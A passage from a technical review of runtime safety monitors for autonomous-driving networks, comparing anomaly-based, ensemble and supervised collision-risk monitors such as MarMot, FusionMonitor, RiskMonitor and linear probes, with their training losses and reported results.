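If the network steers 10 degrees left on the original image, it should steer 10 degrees right on the mirror image. If it steers only 4 degrees right, the score is 6. Four other checks slightly darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, and the steering should stay almost the same. MarMot combines the scores of the last ten images and raises an alert when the result is more than 10% above the highest value in a set of normal laps.

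Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a small four-wheeled robot that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits at up to 0.4 metres a second. They made the robot fail in three ways. They corrupted the camera image with effects such as artificial fog, changed the surroundings by covering a line or adding an obstacle, or used a faulty driving network. The mirror check performed best overall:

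| Cause of failure | Caught on circuit 1 | Caught on circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted image | 35% | 65% |
| Changed surroundings | 44% | 56% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 100% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in normal laps on circuit 1, but raised them in 10% of normal laps on circuit 2. The best SelfOracle variant caught at most 27% of the failures from corrupted images and 12% of those from faulty networks. The monitor's perfect score for faulty networks is partly due to longer drives, which gave it more chances to raise the single alert that counted as catching a failure. Robots with faulty networks stayed on the track for an average of 40 seconds on circuit 1 and 20 on circuit 2, whereas those with corrupted images or changed surroundings left it after five to seven seconds.

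Ayerdi and colleagues also ran their MarMot comparison on Udacity recordings of DAVE-2. Their recordings and those used by Grewal and colleagues both came from the ThirdEye research, but the results conflict. In the MarMot comparison, an ensemble of ten networks caught 26% of the weather failures and 22% of the faulty-network failures. Grewal and colleagues report 92% in milder weather and 95% for faulty networks, also with ten networks. SelfOracle's best variant caught every weather failure in the MarMot comparison, with false alarms in 17% of the normal laps.

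The two studies set their thresholds differently, but that cannot explain the whole gap. In the MarMot comparison, the ensemble's AUROC for faulty networks, which does not depend on the threshold, was 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random scores. This may be because Ayerdi and colleagues built the ensemble for each fault from networks with that same fault, which could agree on a wrong steering angle. The ranking of these methods depends on details of the set-up, so a developer could not choose among them from either study alone.

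### Unusual scenes and dangerous scenes

The main objection to all these monitors is that they measure unfamiliarity or uncertainty rather than danger. An empty road under fresh snow looks very different from sunny training images, but a car may drive along it safely. A crash can also involve only familiar objects, as when a car in the next lane cuts in and brakes on a dry, bright motorway.

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of danger too. If a car can pass an obstacle safely on either side, some networks may steer left and others right. Networks trained on the same data may also all make the same mistake. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make a similar point about driving models that predict several possible paths for each road user. The spread of those paths shows how ambiguous the road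 user's future movement is, not how likely the car's own plan is to lead to a collision.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested half of this objection. They repeated their alterations in a form mild enough that the robot completed its laps without leaving the track. On circuit 1, the mirror check raised an alert in 50% of the laps with mildly corrupted images. It caught only 35% of the drives in which severe corruption led to a failure. Its AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless drives was 39.6%, and no monitor in the comparison exceeded 60%.

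The check did much better on circuit 2, with an AUROC of 86.4%. For changed surroundings, the AUROC was about 54% on both circuits, little better than chance. For faulty networks it was 100%, so some threshold would have perfectly separated the harmful faults from the harmless ones. The threshold in use was too low and produced alerts in 53% of the harmless laps on circuit 1. A developer who sets the threshold from normal laps alone cannot know how much higher it should be.

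According to Xiong and colleagues, a 2025 survey of runtime monitors by Ferreira and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it detects incorrect predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. The survey's reason was that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. By that standard, recognizing every snowy image does not show that a monitor can predict a crash.

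Xiong and colleagues applied the standard to four end-to-end driving models on nuScenes, a set of real-world driving recordings. They compared their own monitor, which learns from plans labelled by whether they would hit something, with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and other methods. The version that also uses the predicted paths of other road users had a significantly higher AUROC than every alternative on all four models, and a significantly higher average precision on three. Xiong and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but their comparison tests the alternatives outside lane keeping and simulated weather, where ensembles had looked strongest.

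### The reconstruction method on Apollo's messages

Cheng and colleagues provide a closer test of the objection because they gave two kinds of monitor the same information. They compared EvoEye, their supervised monitor for Apollo, with an autoencoder they built in the style of SelfOracle. Both read the messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. They trained the autoencoder only on frames without a collision and used its reconstruction error as the risk score.

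The table gives the frame-level results for the two alert thresholds.

| Logical scenario (unsafe frames) | Target FPR | Recall | Precision | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in (3.8%) | 5% | 11.1% | 5.7% | 57.9% | 4.7% |
| | 1% | 1.5% | 3.3% | | |
| Unprotected intersection (15.3%) | 5% | 23.4% | 32.6% | 71.4% | 26.8% |
| | 1% | 7.2% | 28.7% | | |

On the highway, the reconstruction error barely helped predict collisions. At the 5% target, the published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 11% of the unsafe frames and 7% of the safe ones. At the 1% target, its precision was below the share of unsafe frames in the data, so random alerts would have been right slightly more often.

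The intersection results are clearly better than chance, with about a third of the alerts correct at the 5% target, but plain time-to-collision had an AUROC of 85.7% on the same recordings. The supervised monitor reached 77.4% on the highway and 91.8% at the intersection before any further training, so Apollo's messages contained warning signs that the reconstruction error did not reflect.

SelfOracle's original test gave a much better result, with the best-performing autoencoder reaching an AUROC of 92.4% across the three driving networks. The difference most likely comes from how each experiment produced its crashes. Stocco and Calzana began with networks that drove safely in sunshine and made them fail by adding weather the networks had never seen, so unusual images and danger tended to occur together. In the Apollo experiment, the training and test drives came from the same ranges of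 positions, speeds and timings. The crashes happened in traffic that resembled the training data, so a measure of novelty had little to detect.

Another possible explanation is that the autoencoder was poor. Cheng and colleagues built it as a baseline for their own method and do not describe its design, and SelfOracle's results varied widely between autoencoder designs. Retraining the baseline on more scenarios changed its AUROC by less than one percentage point in either logical scenario. A different autoencoder might do better, but it would still have to detect danger in scenes that are not unusual.

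### The case for monitoring without crash data

SelfOracle and MarMot need only data from normal driving, which is an advantage because collision data is hard to collect. EvoEye's initial training data contained 36 highway crashes and 137 at the intersection. That many crashes are easy to produce in a simulator, but causing them on public roads would be unacceptable. An operator with a safe fleet has plenty of normal driving data but very few recorded crashes.

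Monitors that detect unusual inputs or model uncertainty may also notice failures that nobody has recorded. Stocco and Calzana argue that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time, since developers would otherwise have used them to train a better driving network. A supervised monitor has the same limitation, because it learns the patterns that came before past crashes, and a new kind of camera fault could cause a crash that matches none of those patterns. The Udacity results partly support this argument. In the study by Grewal and colleagues, the ensembles caught more than 90% of the failures without training on any failure, and the failures included cases of both bad weather and faulty networks.

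The Apollo experiment could not show this advantage because every test crash came from the same logical scenario as the crashes used to train the supervised monitor. A fairer comparison would train both monitors under one set of conditions, then test them on sensor faults, road types or weather absent from their training. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the claim that anomaly detectors catch what supervised monitors miss is plausible but untested.

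A monitor that needs no crash data still depends on human judgment. Someone has to decide which driving counts as normal, and if the recordings leave out ordinary rain, rain will trigger frequent alerts. Ayerdi and colleagues tuned each image alteration by hand to keep the road clearly visible. They also note that the mirror check would not work for overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side. A developer could run such a monitor alongside a supervised one to cover unfamiliar conditions, but the car would then have to handle false alarms from both.

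## How does a monitor learn from recorded collisions?

A supervised monitor learns from drives whose outcome is known. Its training data contains some frames from shortly before a collision and many others, and an algorithm adjusts the monitor until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

*Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving* (2017) describes an early example of a model learning from recorded collisions. In two of its scenarios, a delay before the simulated car set off determined whether it hit a second vehicle or missed it. The simulator detected the collisions, so nobody had to label the runs by hand. The researchers kept up to five seconds of each run before the collision, or before the closest approach if the vehicles missed each other, and cut this recording into overlapping five-frame examples. The test examples came from the same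 runs as the training examples, so the model may have been tested on moments nearly identical to those it had trained on.

FusionMonitor, the monitor inside EvoEye, also reads five frames at a time, but Cheng and colleagues tested it on separate runs.

### From Apollo's messages to a risk score

Suppose the ego vehicle is on the highway and a car in the next lane begins to drift into its lane. FusionMonitor takes four inputs from Apollo's messages at that moment: the states of the detected obstacles, the paths Apollo predicts for them, the ego vehicle's planned path, and the control commands.

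The number of obstacles changes from frame to frame, but the later parts of the monitor need an input of fixed length. FusionMonitor therefore runs the same small neural network on every obstacle, which turns each one into a list of numbers h_i. Attention pooling then gives each obstacle a weight α_i and adds up the weighted lists:

z = Σ α_i · h_i

The weights add up to 1, and the monitor learns to set them during training. The drifting car might get a weight of 0.7 and two distant cars 0.2 and 0.1. The result z has the same length for two obstacles as for twenty. A second shared network, with its own attention pooling, processes the predicted paths in the same way.

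The planned path and the control commands need no pooling. FusionMonitor joins the points of the planned path into one list and passes it through a small network. Another small network processes the commands. All these networks are multilayer perceptrons, whose layers compute weighted sums of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to the results.

FusionMonitor then joins the four lists end to end, and another network combines them into one list for the frame. A conflict between modules can affect the score from this step on. In the example, each message could look normal on its own, but the drifting car's predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's planned path and the control commands contain no braking.

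The network cannot check the planned path against each car in turn, because pooling merges all the predicted paths into one summary before the network combines them with the planned path. The network can detect a conflict only if that summary preserves the relevant details.

The lists for the latest five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, go in order into another small network. A classifier reduces its output to a single number a, and a sigmoid function converts that number into the risk score s:

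s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

If a is −2, the score is 0.12. If a is 2, the score is 0.88.

The whole monitor has about 25,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It scores one five-frame window in 2.49 milliseconds on a CPU and 3.06 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is slower because moving the data takes more time than the calculation. Cheng and colleagues timed it on a server's processor, not a car's computer, but a driving system typically updates its commands every 50 to 100 milliseconds, which leaves a wide margin.

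### The training loss

Each training example is a five-frame window with the label y of its latest frame (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss:

ℓ = −[y · ln(s) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − s)]

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. For an unsafe frame, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.1 gives 2.30 and a score of 0.01 gives 4.61. For a safe frame the losses are mirrored, so a score of 0.9 gives 2.30.

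If the monitor cannot distinguish ten windows and three of them led to a crash, the loss is lowest when it gives all ten a score of 0.3. With enough data, the score therefore approaches the probability of a collision. The highway training set contains only 36 crashes, and Cheng and colleagues do not report whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk.

Their formula gives every frame the same weight, although only 4.1% of the highway training frames are unsafe. Low scores are correct for most frames, so 0.5 is not a natural alert threshold. By contrast, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) train a monitor for a road-mapping network and give failures more weight the rarer they are.

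### Results on single frames

The table shows FusionMonitor's results after this first training, before any of EvoEye's later rounds.

| Logical scenario | Target FPR | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | 5% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 30.1% | 77.4% | 21.9% |
| | 1% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 29.1% | | |
| Unprotected intersection | 5% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 67.8% | 91.8% | 71.8% |
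| | 1% | 25.2% | 86.3% | 39.0% | | |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A monitor that flagged every highway frame would have 100% recall but 3.8% precision, and its F1-score would be about 7%.

With a target false-positive rate of 5%, FusionMonitor flagged far more unsafe frames than the best rule or reconstruction baseline, whose recall was 11.1% on the highway and 35.0% at the intersection. But it missed about half of the unsafe highway frames, and nearly four out of five of its highway alerts were false. The published figures imply that it flagged about 610 of the 1,242 unsafe highway frames and about 2,200 safe ones, an actual false-positive rate of 7.0%. The threshold came from only 25 validation runs, so some deviation from the target is unsurprising. At the intersection, the actual rate was about 4.8%.

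Precision is lower on the highway than at the intersection, in large part because unsafe frames are rarer there. If they had been as common as at the intersection, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 56% instead of 21.7%. The highway also seems to be a harder problem, since its AUROC is lower and AUROC does not depend on how common unsafe frames are. This may be because the monitor learned from only 36 highway crashes, compared with 137 at the intersection, and the highway scenario has twice as many adjustable parameters.

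### Does the monitor need every module?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the messages from different modules complement each other. They tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They started with perception alone and added one module at a time. The F1-scores are for the 5% target.

| Inputs | Highway F1 | Highway AUROC | Highway average precision | Intersection F1 | Intersection AUROC | Intersection average precision |
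|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 28.3% | 71.9% | 18.4% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 66.0% |
| + prediction | 28.9% | 73.2% | 17.2% | 60.8% | 90.0% | 64.1% |
| + planning | 26.7% | 74.2% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 91.0% | 69.8% |
| + control (full monitor) | 30.1% | 77.4% | 21.9% | 67.8% | 91.8% | 71.8% |

The full monitor is best in every column, but perception alone comes close, with an F1 1.8 points lower on the highway and 5.8 points lower at the intersection. The predicted paths add little or nothing, and they lower all three measures at the intersection, perhaps because Apollo calculates them from the perceived obstacles and they contain little new information.

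The planned path clearly helps at the intersection. On the highway it lowers F1, but adding the control commands then raises F1 above that of the perception-only version. A command to brake hard may show that Apollo has already reacted to a conflict. Alternatively, the planned path and control commands may mainly reveal the ego vehicle's own motion. FusionMonitor does not read Apollo's localization messages, so the perception-only version may have lacked the car's speed.

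Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues repeated their retraining experiments three times, but they report no repeats or error ranges for this ablation. A second comparison suggests how large the chance variation could be. With one, three, five and seven frames per window, the highway F1 was 22.5%, 29.0%, 30.1% and 28.5%, and the intersection F1 was 63.8%, 65.5%, 67.8% and 65.2%. Several frames are clearly better than one on the highway. But the highway F1 fell by 1.6 points from five frames to seven, even though the longer window contains everything in the shorter one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a longer history adds noise. Whatever the cause, the fall is almost as large as the 1.8 points that the three extra modules gained together.

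Both comparisons used the test set. If Cheng and colleagues also chose the five-frame window because it performed best on that set, their main results are slightly too favourable.

The experiment did not include a monitor without perception, which would have been informative. Advani and colleagues tried something similar on VAD, an end-to-end driving model. Their monitor predicted large planning errors with an AUROC of 92.4% from the car's own motion, its driving command and its planned path, without any list of other road users. They defined a large error as an average of more than 2 metres between the planned path and the reference path, and they warn that predicting this from the planned path is partly circular. Planning and control messages alone might also perform almost as well as the full set on Apollo's collisions, though the VAD result does not carry over directly. The ablation supports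 a narrower claim than Cheng and colleagues make. Planning and control messages probably help at the intersection, but the evidence that prediction messages help is weak.

### Forecasting a distance instead of a crash

A monitor can also learn to forecast a continuous safety metric, as in the aircraft-taxiing example from Sharifi and colleagues. They also tested the method on the lane-keeping network DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. The metric is again the distance from the centre minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or above is a violation. The forecaster predicts the metric for each of the next three seconds, using its values over the last three seconds, the network's steering angles over the same period, the weather and the car's starting position.

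Each forecast comes as a set of quantiles. The 0.995 quantile is a value that the true metric should exceed only 0.5% of the time. The forecaster that did best in the study, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, learns a quantile q through a lopsided loss. If the true value is y and the forecast is ŷ, the loss is

q · (y − ŷ) if the forecast is too low, and (1 − q) · (ŷ − y) if it is too high.

For q = 0.995, the penalty is 0.995 for a forecast that is 1 metre too low and 0.005 for one that is 1 metre too high. Training therefore pushes the forecast to be pessimistic.

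Suppose the 0.995 quantile for the next three seconds is −2.0, −0.8 and 0.3 metres. The monitor raises an alert because the highest value is above zero. If the median forecast peaks at −1.5 metres, a monitor that used the median would stay silent. The choice of quantile thus has the same role as FusionMonitor's alert threshold, as the driving results show:

| Quantile | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
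| 0.5 (median) | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 0.95 | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.975 | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| 0.995 | 98.5% | 60.5% |

These are averages over 30 training runs. They look much better than FusionMonitor's, but the task was easier in several ways. The car was alone on the track, and the monitor had to predict only whether it would drift too far from the centre. Sharifi and colleagues also split the recordings by time, so the test windows came from later parts of the drives used for training. They count a window as a violation even if the system has already crossed the limit. In many taxiing runs the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real centreline, so many violations in that test had probably already begun.

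The two training targets need different data. A collision label changes only when a crash happens, so FusionMonitor can't learn from an uneventful drive how close the car came to crashing. The metric has a value at every time step, and the margins vary even in a drive without a violation. This may be why 175 short driving episodes, about 50 minutes in total, were enough to train a usable forecaster. The taxiing dataset was far larger, with 1,996 scenarios of about 200 seconds each.

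A monitor trained on a continuous target still needs recorded violations. The aircraft also had to keep its heading within 5 degrees of the centreline, and it broke this rule in fewer scenarios than the distance rule. At the 0.995 quantile, the forecaster's precision was 92.4% for distance but only 30.8% for heading. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a large and varied set of violations is crucial.

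The car also has to measure the forecaster's metric while driving, because the forecaster takes past values as input. Satellite positioning can supply the distance from a centreline, according to Sharifi and colleagues, and a front radar can supply the data for time-to-collision. FusionMonitor, by contrast, needs the true collision time only for training. Traffic also makes it harder to choose a metric. The smallest gap to any road user would be low beside every parked car, and the sudden drop in time-to-collision when a car cuts in is difficult to forecast from past values. Someone must choose the metric in advance, as with a fixed rule, and the monitor will miss hazards that the metric leaves out.

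In return, a distance forecast gives the rest of the car more information. A FusionMonitor score of 0.8 means that a collision is likely within three seconds, but it doesn't show when the collision will happen or how large the margin is. A distance forecast predicts in which second the car will cross the limit and by how much, so the car could correct a small drift and stop for a large one. Cheng and colleagues did not include a forecaster among their baselines, so it is unknown which prediction target would work better on Apollo's crashes.

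### Near misses in the training data

Frames with nearly the same danger can get opposite labels. For example, a car might cut in front of Apollo in two almost identical highway runs. In one, Apollo brakes just in time and stops 20 centimetres behind the car. In the other, Apollo brakes a tenth of a second later and hits it. The 60 frames from the three seconds before the impact are labelled unsafe, but the matching 60 frames from the near miss are all labelled safe.

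The label records only whether a collision followed, which depends partly on Apollo's own reaction. This makes sense for a monitor that can take control away from Apollo, because it should do so when Apollo is about to fail, not when it is about to brake successfully. But a tiny difference in timing can decide whether there is a collision, and with a few dozen crashes the monitor has little chance to learn how often similar situations end badly. Some of the 2,200 or so highway frames that count as FusionMonitor's false alarms may have been near misses, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how many.

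One remedy is to label each scene with an estimate of its risk instead of its single outcome. In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues (2018) estimated the risk of highway scenes by Monte Carlo simulation, running each scene many times with random variation. If 30 of 100 runs end in a crash, the label is 0.3, so a near miss no longer gets the same label as an empty road. They predicted collisions 10 to 20 seconds ahead and found that simulated data could improve predictions on real data.

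This would be slow with a complete driving system such as Apollo. At 20 frames a second, the highway training set amounts to 36 minutes of driving, which took six hours to collect. Running 100 three-second continuations from a single frame would add five minutes of driving.

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) labels near-collisions directly, alongside real collisions. For each event, several people marked the earliest moment at which the driver could have intervened, and the alert interval runs from then until the event. An alert in this interval counts as correct even when no collision follows. *BADAS* (2025), which trains a video model on the same recordings, argues that near-collisions are valuable training data because they are much more common than collisions.

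*Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* (2021) calls the definition of a near miss arbitrary, since it usually depends on a "sudden" manoeuvre that people identify by hand. *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents* (2018), which used recordings from more than 100 taxis, defines it as an accident that the driver avoided by braking or steering. Read literally, this could include ordinary braking behind a slowing car. The 2018 study also graded risk by time-to-collision and left out videos where this was between 0.5 and 2 seconds, to make high and low risk visually distinct, but a monitor on the road has to assess those intermediate cases too.

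Human near misses are also uncertain evidence about a self-driving car, because a driver's successful swerve does not show whether Apollo would have crashed. Disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over, come from the system itself. Advani and colleagues cite work by Kuhn and colleagues that predicts disengagements from the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects. A disengagement can give the monitor an example of when to warn without a crash, but a cautious safety driver may take over in situations that the car would have handled.

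## How can a monitor read the internal signals of an end-to-end driving model?

A monitor can learn which patterns in an end-to-end model's internal numbers tend to come before a dangerous plan, even though those numbers, unlike Apollo's messages, have no agreed meaning.

A monitor can read a driving model's internal signals more easily when the model groups them by object. UniAD, an influential end-to-end planner, tracks road users, forecasts their movement and plans a path. It keeps a list of 256 numbers, called a token, for each road user it tracks and another for its own plan. The end-to-end planners VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive also use tokens.

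The planner's last layers turn these tokens into quantities a person can read. They produce several possible paths for each road user and one planned path for the ego vehicle, with a position every half second for the next three seconds. A monitor can read the tokens, these decoded paths or both.

### Predicting the planner's collision loss

Developers train a planner by reducing a loss with many terms. One term, the collision loss, is positive when the planned path comes too close to another road user. Developers can calculate it only from recordings, which show where everyone went next. Xiong and colleagues train a small second network, RiskMonitor, to predict from the planner's current signals whether this loss would be positive. Training the monitor does not change the planner.

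RiskMonitor predicts a yes or no instead of the size of the loss. The loss adds up areas of overlap and ignores speed, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean a worse crash.

The simpler version, RiskMonitor-T, reads only tokens. It compares the planning token with the token of each road user a and gives that road user a weight:

w_a = exp(q · k_a / √d) / Σ_b exp(q · k_b / √d)

Here q comes from the planning token, k_a comes from the road user's token, d is the length of q and k_a, and the sum runs over all road users. The monitor uses these weights to add up the road users' information, and further layers turn the result into a score between 0 and 1. FusionMonitor also weights road users, but it sets the weights before it uses the planned path. In RiskMonitor-T the plan affects the weights, so an oncoming car can count for more when the ego vehicle plans to turn left across its path.

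RiskMonitor-G also reads the decoded paths. It receives 119 numbers for each road user. Most are offsets between the road user's predicted position and the ego vehicle's planned position at each half-second step, for each of the six possible paths the planner predicts for that road user. The rest give the probability of each path, the road user's size, heading, type and current position, and the planner's confidence score for the detection.

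A separate part of RiskMonitor-G gives each road user its own risk score r_a. The final score is

s = σ(c + max_a r_a)

where c is the output of the token-reading part and σ is the sigmoid function. The formula takes the maximum because one collision is enough. Twenty harmless cars cannot average out a dangerous one.

### Training when dangerous plans are rare

Few plans come close to another road user, so a monitor could reach a low average loss by giving every plan a low score. Xiong and colleagues train four copies of the monitor, each on all the dangerous plans and a quarter of the safe ones, and average their scores. If 80 of 1,000 plans were dangerous, each copy would train on those 80 and 230 safe plans, which would raise the dangerous share from 8% to 26%.

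They also replace the usual cross-entropy with the focal loss. For a dangerous plan with score s, it is

ℓ = −α · (1 − s)² · ln(s)

For a safe plan, s and 1 − s swap places and the weight is 1 − α. With α = 0.75, a dangerous plan weighs three times as much as a safe one, which roughly cancels the remaining imbalance. The squared factor shrinks the loss for plans that the monitor already gets right. A dangerous plan with a score of 0.1 has about 1,800 times the loss of one with a score of 0.9, compared with 22 times under cross-entropy.

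Because of this reweighting, a score of 0.3 no longer approximates a 30% risk, and a developer who wanted probabilities would have to calibrate the scores afterwards.

### A dangerous plan is not a crash

Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on nuScenes. The planner proposes a path from the recorded sensor data, but the car in the recording follows its human driver's path, so none of the plans counted as dangerous, or "positive", is a recorded crash. A plan is positive if it would bring the ego vehicle within 1 metre of a road user's recorded position in the next three seconds.

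Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the plans are positive, depending on the planner. In UniAD's own evaluation, only 0.61% of plans have a collision at the three-second mark. The gap is partly due to the 1-metre margin, and partly because Xiong and colleagues take UniAD's plan before its last step, which shifts the path away from obstacles.

The 1-metre label also ignores speed. A plan to pass slowly 80 centimetres from a parked car gets the same label as one that cuts across a cyclist's path at 50 km/h. The planner also never controls the car, so the test cannot show whether its next plan, half a second later, would have corrected the first.

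### Results on recorded driving

The main alternative is an overlap rule. At each half-second step, it draws a box around the ego vehicle's planned position and checks whether any road user's most likely predicted position falls within 1 metre of it. The score is the total overlap. The same test defines the label, but uses recorded positions instead of predicted ones. When Xiong and colleagues gave the rule the true future positions and the ego vehicle's true heading, it reproduced every label, so its mistakes come from the planner's outputs.

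The table gives percentages for the 150 nuScenes validation scenes, which were not used to train the monitors. Frames from the same 20-second scene resemble each other, so Xiong and colleagues calculated the 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) by resampling whole scenes.

| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 50% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
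| UniAD | Overlap rule | 78.6 [72.6–84.2] | 36.6 [23.6–55.6] | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| | RiskMonitor-T | 82.4 [77.7–86.4] | 36.0 [25.1–46.6] | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| | RiskMonitor-G | 90.3 [85.9–94.0] | 61.8 [48.8–72.9] | 63.1 | 37.2 |
| VAD | Overlap rule | 71.6 [66.7–76.3] | 37.9 [28.3–47.0] | 27.7 | 11.1 |
| | RiskMonitor-T | 85.1 [81.9–88.1] | 40.2 [30.3–49.3] | 35.4 | 22.7 |
| | RiskMonitor-G | 90.7 [88.3–92.7] | 51.0 [40.9–59.8] | 46.5 | 37.4 |
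| GenAD | Overlap rule | 76.9 [71.9–81.4] | 44.2 [34.6–52.7] | 66.0 | 14.7 |
| | RiskMonitor-T | 87.3 [83.7–90.4] | 46.1 [36.9–55.1] | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| | RiskMonitor-G | 90.3 [87.3–92.8] | 56.0 [48.3–63.8] | 59.3 | 42.8 |
| SparseDrive | Overlap rule | 77.8 [72.4–82.8] | 47.5 [37.2–57.9] | 72.8 | 15.2 |
| | RiskMonitor-T | 87.6 [84.7–90.3] | 46.0 [36.2–55.3] | 43.3 | 28.0 |
| | RiskMonitor-G | 90.8 [88.0–93.1] | 54.6 [45.7–63.3] | 54.3 | 36.8 |

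RiskMonitor-G beats the rule on UniAD by 11.7 points in AUROC (interval 8.3 to 15.1) and by 25.2 points in average precision (interval 9.5 to 36.5). Of its leads over the rule in these two measures, only the one in average precision on SparseDrive could be chance, because the interval for that difference (−0.9 to 14.9) includes zero.

RiskMonitor-T, which uses only the tokens, does not differ significantly from the rule in average precision on any planner. On UniAD, adding the offsets raised average precision by 17.2 points, and scoring each road user separately raised it by another 8.7. Adding the calculated overlap as an input did not help, presumably because the network can compute it from the offsets.

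Deep ensembles do poorly here as a plain measure of uncertainty, although they did well in the lane-keeping experiments. Xiong and colleagues retrained parts of UniAD five times and measured how far apart the five planned endpoints were. This spread had an AUROC of 59.9%. When the five versions instead voted using the overlap rule, the AUROC rose to 81.5%. The improvement came from comparing the plan with the other road users.

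A monitor with an AUROC of 90% still raises many false alerts. When RiskMonitor-G is set to catch 70% of the dangerous plans, more than half of its alerts are false. It misses about half of the dangerous episodes at a threshold that allows one false alarm every two minutes.

### Where the overlap rule wins

At 50% recall, the hand-written rule has higher precision than RiskMonitor-G on GenAD (66.0% against 59.3%) and on SparseDrive (72.8% against 54.3%). At 70% recall, the rule's precision falls to about 15% on both models.

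The rule is usually right when it predicts an overlap, but it predicts one for only 45% to 61% of the dangerous plans. It gives all other plans a score of zero, so it cannot rank them. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 plans are dangerous and the rule predicts an overlap for 60 plans, 44 of them dangerous. Its precision on those 60 is 73%. To reach 70% recall, it must find 56 dangerous plans, 12 more than it has. The other 36 dangerous plans are scattered among 940 plans with equal scores, so finding 12 of them means flagging about 313 of the 940 at random. Precision drops to 56 out of 373, or 15%.

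The rule's apparent wins at 50% recall are uncertain because that level is close to the point where the rule runs out of non-zero scores. On SparseDrive, the interval for the rule's precision runs from 32.2% to 80.3%, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two monitors at 50% recall. Still, a developer who wants few alerts, most of them right, may get them from the rule, which needs no training and which anyone can check. The learned monitor is worth training for the dangerous plans in which the planner predicts no conflict.

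### Road users that the planner missed

In a modular system, a car that perception fails to detect is missing from every later message, but an end-to-end model's tokens may retain some trace of it. Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the positives involve an object that the planner did not detect. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the safe plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 75.0% of these cases on VAD and 77.6% on SparseDrive, about the same share as when the planner had detected the object.

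On UniAD, the monitor caught 17.5% of cases involving undetected objects (7 of about 40), compared with 78.8% for detected objects. UniAD passes on only the road users it tracks, so its later parts have no token or path for the rest. The number of cases is small for every planner, but the contrast suggests that a developer who wants a monitor to compensate for missed detections should check what the planner discards before the monitor reads its signals.

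### A linear probe for road users, plan and map

RiskMonitor combines its inputs through several layers. A simpler approach is a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use one for each of three sources: the road users ("actors"), the ego vehicle's motion and plan, and the map. For a token x from source s, the risk value is

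ℓ = w_s · x + b_s

The list of weights w_s is the source's "risk direction". The further a token points in that direction, the higher its risk value.

A scene produces many tokens, and a single dangerous one should be able to trigger an alert. The Structured Representation Probe therefore combines all N risk values with a smooth version of the maximum:

g = τ · ln[(1/N) · Σ exp(ℓ_n / τ)]

A sigmoid then turns g into a score between 0 and 1. g approaches the highest risk value as τ approaches zero and the average as τ becomes very large. Liang and colleagues use τ = 1.

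If nine tokens have a risk value of −3 and a tenth has a value of 4, their average is −2.3, which would give a score of 0.09. The smooth maximum is 1.7, which gives 0.85. Because the smooth maximum divides by N, the score stays the same if every token appears twice, but harmless tokens can dilute a dangerous one. Adding 90 more tokens at −3 lowers the score to 0.37. RiskMonitor-G avoids this by taking the true maximum over road users.

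The probe learns from failures in simulation. A frame is labelled positive if, within the next two seconds, the planner is involved in a collision, runs a red light or stop sign, or leaves its route. During training, three extra outputs predict moving-object collisions, static-object collisions and rule violations separately. The alert doesn't use these outputs, but training with them raised the probe's AUROC on one planner from 79.3% to 83.3%.

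The whole probe has between 800 and 2,300 parameters, compared with about 25,000 for FusionMonitor. It adds at most 2.7% to the planner's running time.

### Results in closed-loop simulation

Liang and colleagues ran three planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Each planner controlled the car, so its own driving produced the failures. The researchers used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

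Temporal consistency, which measures how much the planned path and controls change from one moment to the next, was generally the strongest of the three competing monitors. The table compares it with the probe. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve and closely resembles average precision. Both recall columns use a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe frames.

| Planner | Monitor | PR-AUC | AUROC | Recall by frame | Recall by failure |
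|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 12.7% | 71.5% | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| | Probe | 26.1% | 83.3% | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 16.7% | 75.1% | 17.5% | 57.3% |
| | Probe | 33.9% | 86.8% | 43.9% | 72.5% |
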